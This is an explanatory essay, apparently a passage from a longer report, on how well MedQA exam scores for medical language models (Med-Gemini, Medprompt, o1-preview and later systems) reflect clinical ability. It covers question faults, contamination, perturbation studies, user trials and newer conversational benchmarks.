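The formula assumes that the two scores are independent, but both systems answered the same questions and probably got many of the same ones wrong. A paired test, such as McNemar's, allows for this by counting only the questions that one system got right and the other got wrong. If there were 100 such questions, Med-Gemini would have got 56 of them right and Medprompt 44. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 27% of the time. If there were only 30, split 21 to 9, that probability would be about 4%, and Med-Gemini's lead would look real. But both systems would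 then have to have missed the same 104 questions, out of 113 that Med-Gemini missed and 125 that Medprompt missed.

The paired test requires both systems' answers to every question, but the two papers report only totals. Stanford AIMS's *MedHELM MedQA* has this data for some newer models, with question-by-question results for 13 models on 1,000 questions.

### Faults in the test

Google also recruited 18 US primary care physicians to check the test itself, with at least three reviewing each question. They first answered without seeing the official answer and noted any missing information they needed, such as a figure or a lab result. Then they saw the official answer and could change their own.

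To combine these reviews, Google repeatedly drew three reviewers at random for each question and counted a fault when all three agreed on it. On average, 3.8% of questions were missing information, 2.9% had a wrong official answer and 0.7% had more than one correct answer. These add up to 7.4%, or about 94 questions, which is nearly eight times Med-Gemini's lead over Medprompt.

Excluding faulty questions raised Med-Gemini's score from 91.1% to 91.8%. When Google required only a majority of each committee to agree that a question was faulty, it excluded up to 20.9% of the questions and the score rose to 92.9%. Neither figure is comparable with Medprompt's score, because Google did not rescore Medprompt on the remaining questions.

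The score rose surprisingly little. If Google excluded all 94 questions, Med-Gemini must have matched the official answer on about 78 of them, far more than guessing would achieve. Many may have been answerable after all, for example because the text gave enough information without the missing figure. The physicians may also have been wrong about some, since they were generalists who spent about four minutes on each question. A more worrying possibility is that Med-Gemini got some official answers from its training data or the web.

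The physicians often disagreed with one another as well. Their answers overlapped by about 50% on average before they saw the official answer and about 75% afterwards. The official answer evidently influenced them, so they may have missed some mistakes in it.

### o1-preview reaches 96%

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, a general model trained to reason at length before it answers. Two months later, Nori and colleagues reported in *From Medprompt to o1* that the model scored 96.0% on MedQA without medical fine-tuning, web search or solved examples. Six of the paper's seven authors worked at Microsoft and one worked at OpenAI.

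The paper attributes the 96.0% to simple prompting, but according to a chart published by Microsoft, o1-preview scored 94.9% with a simple prompt, and a vote over 15 runs added the other 1.1 points. Even the 94.9% is 3.8 points above Med-Gemini's score, or nearly four standard errors, so chance is very unlikely to explain the gap.

| System | Medical fine-tuning | Web search | MedQA score |
|---|---|---|---|
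| Med-Gemini-L 1.0, search off | Yes | No | 87.2% |
| GPT-4 with Medprompt | No | No | 90.2% |
| Med-Gemini-L 1.0 | Yes | Yes | 91.1% |
| o1-preview, no vote | No | No | 94.9% |
| o1-preview, vote over 15 runs | No | No | 96.0% |

Solved examples, which had helped GPT-4, made o1-preview worse. Five random examples lowered its score by 1.4 points, and five similar to the question, chosen much as Medprompt chose them, lowered it by 2.2. Nori and colleagues suggest that the examples may have confused the model. Longer reasoning helped, with o1-preview scoring 94.3% when prompted to hurry and 95.1% when prompted to take its time. OpenAI had in effect trained the model to do some of what Medprompt had used examples to get GPT-4 to do.

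To check whether o1-preview was relying on memorized questions, the team tested it on Japan's February 2024 national medical licensing exam, held after the model's training data ended. On 275 text-only questions in the original Japanese, o1-preview scored 98.2%, well above the usual pass mark of about 80%. This score also seems to include a vote, since the simple prompt scored 95.6%. The result is good evidence that the model could answer new exam questions, but memorization may still have raised its MedQA score.

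Nori and colleagues concluded that o1-preview had nearly saturated many medical benchmarks, leaving little room for higher scores. They cited Google's review of MedQA and suggested that the model might have reached the test's noise ceiling, where the remaining errors come from faults in the questions. If 2.9% of the official answers are wrong, a doctor who always gave the medically correct answer would score about 97%.

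### Scores since 2024

Scores have barely risen since. The full version of o1 leads Vals AI's *MedQA* leaderboard, last updated in April 2026, with 96.52%, followed by GPT 5.1 with 96.38% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with 96.37%. The top ten models are within 0.7 points of one another. They include GPT 5 Mini, which costs one-sixtieth as much as o1 per word of input. Vals AI has stopped testing new models on MedQA because the benchmark is saturated.

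These scores are not directly comparable with Google's and Microsoft's. Vals AI used 2,000 questions, so at least 727 came from outside the 1,273-question test set, and developers may have trained their models on those 727. On Vals AI's test, o1-preview scored only 93.01%.

Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) compared three general models with two specialised tools for clinicians on 500 MedQA questions in *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*. GPT-5 scored 96.2%, Gemini 3 Pro 94.6% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 91.4%, while OpenEvidence scored 89.6% and UpToDate Expert AI 88.4%. GPT-5's lead over each tool was statistically significant under McNemar's test. Its 1.6-point lead over Gemini was not, and neither were the differences between Claude and the two tools.

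The study later appeared in *Nature Medicine* with newer general models, as reported in TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*. In the journal's *Peer Review File* (2026), a reviewer of the first version accepted that general models might well score highly on such tests but saw "fundamental flaws" in the study's design and claims. Spichak (2026), in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, describes the heated debate that followed.

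Companies still advertise MedQA scores. System Health, which sells a medical AI service, says it scored 97.4% on the same 500 questions, tying Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The *Nature Medicine* study compared finished products, whose makers do not fully disclose how the products work, so it cannot isolate the effect of medical training. Google's MedGemma, a family of small open models, allows a more direct comparison. *MedGemma* (Golden and Pilgrim, 2025) describes the models as a starting point for health developers. According to a copy of the model card hosted by AlphaNeural, medical training raised the 4-billion-parameter version's MedQA score from 50.7% to 64.4%. Its score on MedXpertQA, a harder test, rose only from 11.6% to 14.2%.

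The 13.7-point gain on MedQA is much larger than the 3.2 points that self-training added to Med-Gemini. Google trained the two models differently, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that medical training helps most when the original model is weak.

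## Criticism of exam scores and the tests used since, 2023 to 2026

Vivek Natarajan played down exam scores in May 2023, the same month Google published Med-PaLM 2's 86.5%. He said in The Cognitive Revolution's interview *Google’s Med-PaLM and Med-PaLM2 with Vivek Natarajan* that the exam result was "good from a PR perspective" but "not necessarily a good indication of real world utility". He gave the example of Flan-PaLM, whose exam scores had not revealed the weaknesses that raters found in its longer answers.

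Natarajan also described a running debate, partly with people at OpenAI and Microsoft, about whether a model like GPT-4 needed medical training or only good prompts. He favoured training, which he compared to sending the model to medical school. He expected the benefit to appear in doctors' ratings of longer answers for accuracy, reasoning and possible harm, rather than in exam scores, but he had little evidence about GPT-4 at the time. Medprompt beat Med-PaLM 2 six months later, but on exam questions, which did not test his prediction. When Google later compared written answers from GPT-4 and Med-PaLM 2, the results supported him mainly on the risk of harm.

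Later evidence on medical training is mixed. In *Medmarks*, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) tested 61 models on 30 medical benchmarks and compared some medical models with their base models, the general models they were built from. On tasks with a single checkable answer, Google's MedGemma 27B had an average win rate of 50.2% against other models, compared with 46.1% for its base model. Baichuan-M3, another medical model, did slightly worse than its base model on those tasks (59.8% against 60.3%) but clearly better on open-ended ones (56.8% against 51.6%). The Baichuan result fits Natarajan's prediction, although AI models, not doctors, graded the open-ended answers. In *Questioning Our Questions*, Kim and Yoon (2025) combined results from 168 studies and found no substantial advantage for medically trained models over general ones of similar size.

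In the Medprompt paper, Microsoft's Nori and colleagues also wrote that exam questions are designed to test people and don't capture the range and complexity of doctors' work. They warned that better prompting might make a model's remaining errors harder to detect, and that nobody yet knew how pursuing the top score would affect fairness between groups of patients. Even so, both Google's and Microsoft's researchers reported their MedQA scores in their abstracts.

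### Exams supply the facts

The MedQA question about the man back from Cancun states that he had unprotected sex there, gives his urine results and lists four possible causes. In a clinic, he might not mention Cancun unless asked, and a doctor would have to decide which tests to order and identify the cause without a list of options.

A model could therefore be good at exams and bad at the work the exams are supposed to represent. Psychologists use the term "construct validity" for how well a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. In *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) point out that licensing exams are only a proxy for readiness to practice medicine even in people, and that examiners have spent decades refining them by observing people. They see no compelling reason to assume that the exams work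 the same way for language models.

They also tried to measure the problem. For each MedQA question they used, they took the correct answer, which was a drug or a diagnosis, and found ten notes from a large medical centre in which a doctor had recorded that drug or diagnosis in the patient's assessment and plan. They tested seven models on the questions and on the matching patient cases, then calculated

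α = P(correct on the patient's case | correct on the matching MedQA question)

If exam answers predicted clinical ones perfectly, α would be 1. GPT-4 scored 71% on MedQA and 28% on the patient cases. Its α was 0.29, barely above its accuracy on the patient cases, so a correct exam answer was almost no help in predicting how it would do with the patient. For the other six models, α was 3 to 14 points above their overall accuracy on the patient cases, so their exam answers were somewhat predictive.

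The correlation between the models' MedQA scores and their scores on the patient cases is about −0.06, effectively none, when calculated from the table by Alaa and colleagues, although they describe it as modest. Llama 3 ranked sixth of the seven models on MedQA and first on the patient cases.

This is a proof of concept with weaknesses. GPT-4 often gave no answer for the patient cases, which is a failure but does not necessarily show a lack of knowledge. Without GPT-4, the correlation is still only about 0.18. GPT-4's 71% on MedQA is also well below the 78.9% that Microsoft had reported with no solved examples, so the questions or the set-up must have differed. The matching is also crude, since two patients on the same drug may have little else in common.

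Models also score lower on BRIDGE, a larger benchmark from the hospital group Mass General Brigham that uses text from patient records, case reports and consultations. According to Medical Economics' *Medical AI scores high on exams but stumbles on real patient care* (2026), top models can score about 92% on medical exams, but the best score on BRIDGE was 44.8%. BRIDGE differs from the exams in its tasks as well as its text, so the gap does not measure how much exam scores overstate the models' ability.

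In Science News' *Medical AI tools are growing, but are they being tested properly?*, Deborah Raji, one of Alaa's co-authors, says researchers keep using exams because they are "the most available medical tests out there". The interview followed an article that Raji and other colleagues had published in *NEJM AI*. She wants test questions to come from hospitals, based on what staff ask the models to do.

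### Small changes to the questions

A model might also choose the right option because it recognises a familiar pattern, without working through the case. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested this by replacing the correct option in 100 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers". A clinician then checked that this was now the right choice, which left 68 questions. In the question about the man back from Cancun, the change would remove chlamydia from the options, and the model would have to reject lupus, tuberculosis and syphilis.

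All six models did worse on the altered questions. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, the two reasoning models in the study, fell by 9 and 16 points. The others fell by 26 to 38 points, and Llama 3.3 70B dropped from 80.9% to 42.6%. Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that was really reasoning would have kept its score, because the questions still required the same medical reasoning.

That goes a little too far, because exam questions usually ask for the best of the options, while "none of the other answers" is right only if every other option is wrong, which is harder to judge. Bedi and colleagues didn't give the altered questions to any doctors, so no one can tell how much of the drop comes from the extra difficulty. Still, a doctor who had worked out that the man had chlamydia would notice at once that it was missing from the list, and a model that had done the same seems unlikely to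 lose nearly half its score.

The order of the options can also affect a model's answers. Warner and colleagues shuffled the options in most of their multiple-choice benchmarks and found that some leading models changed their answers. On one small benchmark, Grok 4's score varied by 11 points between shuffled runs but by only 2 points when the order was fixed. GPT-5.1's score varied by 5 points with shuffling and 3 without. Medprompt used a vote over shuffled options to reduce this bias in 2023, but the bias evidently persists in newer models.

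Chen, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Answering and Explaining Challenging Medical Questions*, also found lower scores on newer questions. GPT-4's accuracy was more than 12% lower on recent exam-style questions from Medbullets, one of the preparation services behind MedQA, than on MedQA itself. Chen and colleagues conclude that the newer questions are harder. Contamination would produce the same result, since the older questions had more time to enter GPT-4's training data, and the comparison cannot separate the two explanations.

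### When people use the models

The best evidence against relying on exam scores comes from a randomised study at Oxford, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave each of 1,298 UK adults up to two of ten medical scenarios, written as if the participant were the patient. Participants had to say what care they needed, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and which conditions they thought relevant. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, usually a search engine or a trusted website.

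| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The models could nearly always name a relevant condition by themselves, but using them made people worse at naming one and no better at choosing care. People in the control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with people using the models.

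The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, partly because people left out information. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with an incomplete description. People also failed to pick out the right suggestion, since the models offered about two conditions per conversation and only a third of those were correct. In one extreme case, two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

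Bean and colleagues also checked whether MedQA could have predicted these results. They selected 236 MedQA questions about the conditions in their scenarios and compared each model's accuracy on them with the results of the people using it. The two were largely uncorrelated. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users succeeded less than 20% of the time.

The study is limited because its participants were not ill and its models are now old, as the data come from August to October 2024. Newer models may ask better questions and explain their advice more clearly, but a higher exam score would not be evidence that they do.

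Users with medical training may also benefit more from a model. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 students, those using a language model gave the correct top diagnosis 77.5% of the time, against 32.4% for those without one. Medical students presumably know which details to report and can judge the model's suggestions. Doctors have benefited less in some studies, including one cited by Bean and colleagues in which doctors with a model did only slightly better on diagnostic problems than doctors without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone.

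### Publicity for perfect scores

In August 2025 OpenEvidence, which makes a medical search tool for doctors, announced a score of 100% on the USMLE. In the announcement, as quoted by Human Progress, the company calls this a first in history and says it was also the first to pass 90%. Microsoft claimed in 2023 to be the first to pass 90% on MedQA, a different benchmark, so the two claims may not conflict. Discoveries in Health Policy's *OpenEvidence (AI for Docs) Gets 100% on US Medical Licensing Exam* (2025) compares the result with 97% for the general model GPT-5.

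Later that year, OpenEvidence scored nearly seven points below GPT-5 in the MedQA comparison by Vishwanath and colleagues. The questions were different from those in the test where OpenEvidence scored 100%, and the product may have been different too. But a reader who had seen only the 100% score would have expected OpenEvidence to score highest.

In *Benchmark bickering*, Kucharski asks whether people would have called the exam unrepresentative of real medicine if OpenEvidence had done badly, or treated the result as a weakness to fix. A company can choose whether to publish its scores, so the public sees a flattering selection. The incentive to publish good results also explains why a 0.9-point lead over Medprompt was worth reporting, even though chance could easily have produced it.

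### The case for exam scores

Exams have advantages that some of their critics acknowledge. Alaa and colleagues call public benchmarks indispensable and expect them to remain the easiest way to compare new models, because testing a model's usefulness in care usually means installing it in a health system. Exams can also save money and time. A simple run through MedQA can cost a few dollars. The Oxford team needed nearly eight weeks to collect its data and published the results 16 months later, by which time people had moved on to newer models.

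The higher MedQA scores also reflect a real improvement since 2020, when the best system answered little more than a third of the questions correctly. Contamination and practice on similar questions might explain some of the gain, but hardly all of it, since o1-preview did just as well on a new Japanese exam. Even Natarajan, in the interview where he played down MedQA, called it a very useful measure of progress.

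Several studies have compared exam scores with results on other medical tests. The broadest evidence is in *Questioning Our Questions*, in which Kim and Yoon analyzed 702 evaluations of 85 models. They used Spearman's correlation, which compares two rankings and equals 1 when they match exactly and 0 when they are unrelated. Of the 15 benchmarks they compared, MedQA had the highest correlation with clinical performance, at 0.59. The correlation was strong for diagnosis, treatment and medical knowledge, but much weaker for communicating with patients and extracting information from records.

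The 0.59 is probably too favorable to MedQA, because two-thirds of the "clinical" evaluations were themselves multiple-choice, so the figure partly reflects that models that do well on one exam do well on another.

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2025) reports a much higher figure, a correlation of 0.946 between MedQA scores and scores on 100 clinical cases from the medical journal *JAMA*. But that comes from only three models, and with so few, unrelated scores would produce a correlation at least that strong about a fifth of the time.

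More convincing support comes from Luo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Competency, Not Performance*. They ranked 71 models by accuracy on 1,100 questions from MedQA and two other exam sets, then compared the ranking with tests of other kinds, using whichever models appeared in both. Their measure was Kendall's tau:

τ = share of pairs in the same order − share of pairs in the opposite order

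| Compared with | Models in both | τ |
|---|---|---|
| User preferences on medical questions | 36 | 0.57 |
| Expert preferences on medical questions | 21 | 0.44 |
| Safety judgements | 14 | 0.51 |
| Summaries of clinical notes | 14 | −0.30 |

A tau of 0.57 means that the two rankings agree on about 78% of pairs. That can help a hospital narrow a long list of models, but not choose one to summarise notes. The negative result for summaries is not statistically significant, but it gives no reason to think that exam scores help with that choice.

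These correlations also depend on comparing models with widely different MedQA scores. The three models in *Beyond the Leaderboard* scored 85%, 77% and 66%. A model that scores 85% can reasonably be expected to do better on many medical tasks than one that scores 66%, but these studies give no evidence that a model scoring 91.1% would do better than one scoring 90.2%.

### AMIE, HealthBench and MAI-DxO

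Google turned to testing its systems in conversations. Its main study of AMIE, published in *Nature* in 2025 with Natarajan as a senior author, compared the system with 20 primary care doctors in text consultations. Trained actors played the patients in 159 scenarios and did not know whether they were typing to AMIE or to a doctor. AMIE's diagnoses were more accurate, and specialists rated it higher on 30 of 32 measures. Unlike MedQA, the study required AMIE to ask for the facts it needed. But text chat suits a language model better than it suits doctors, who normally see or at least hear their patients.

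OpenAI released HealthBench in May 2025. The team included Karan Singhal, first author of Google's Med-PaLM paper, who had moved to OpenAI. HealthBench consists of 5,000 conversations about health, each ending with a message that the model must answer. Doctors wrote marking criteria for each conversation, such as whether the answer tells the user to get emergency help, and another model marks the answers. A correct answer can therefore lose marks for leaving out something important. On eight models, the exam ranking used by Luo and colleagues agreed with the HealthBench ranking about as well as it did with user preferences (τ = 0.55).

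Microsoft's researchers moved on to step-by-step diagnosis with MAI-DxO, a system that starts with a short description of a patient, then asks questions and orders tests before it commits to a diagnosis. In a study Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026, the system correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, against 36% for generalist physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80% and 47%. In an early version of the work, from June 2025, doctors averaged 20% on the journal's cases, but they were not allowed to look anything up. The later comparison is fairer, although hospital doctors can also consult specialists.

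None of these results comes from treating real patients. AMIE's patients were actors, HealthBench has no patient who can reply to the model's answer, and MAI-DxO worked through simulations of published cases. The Oxford study gives a reason to be careful with simulations. When Bean and colleagues replaced their participants with a language model playing the patient, the simulated patient named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the people did, and its results did not predict which scenarios people would find difficult. Human actors are probably more realistic, but they have rehearsed a case and are not frightened or in pain.

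Researchers also still compare models on MedQA. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) ran 28 systems on the same 1,273 questions that Google and Microsoft used. Its authors say they chose MedQA to allow a controlled comparison, not as a comprehensive measure of clinical reasoning.

*The Value of System 1 Models in Medicine* (2026) reports that four models scored between 92% and 99% on MedQA, and between 63% and 77% on the harder MedXpertQA. The 99%, from Jev 1.14, is above the ceiling of about 97% implied by Google's review of MedQA's official answers. Either the reviewers overcounted the mistakes, or Jev 1.14 has learned to give the official answer even when it is wrong.
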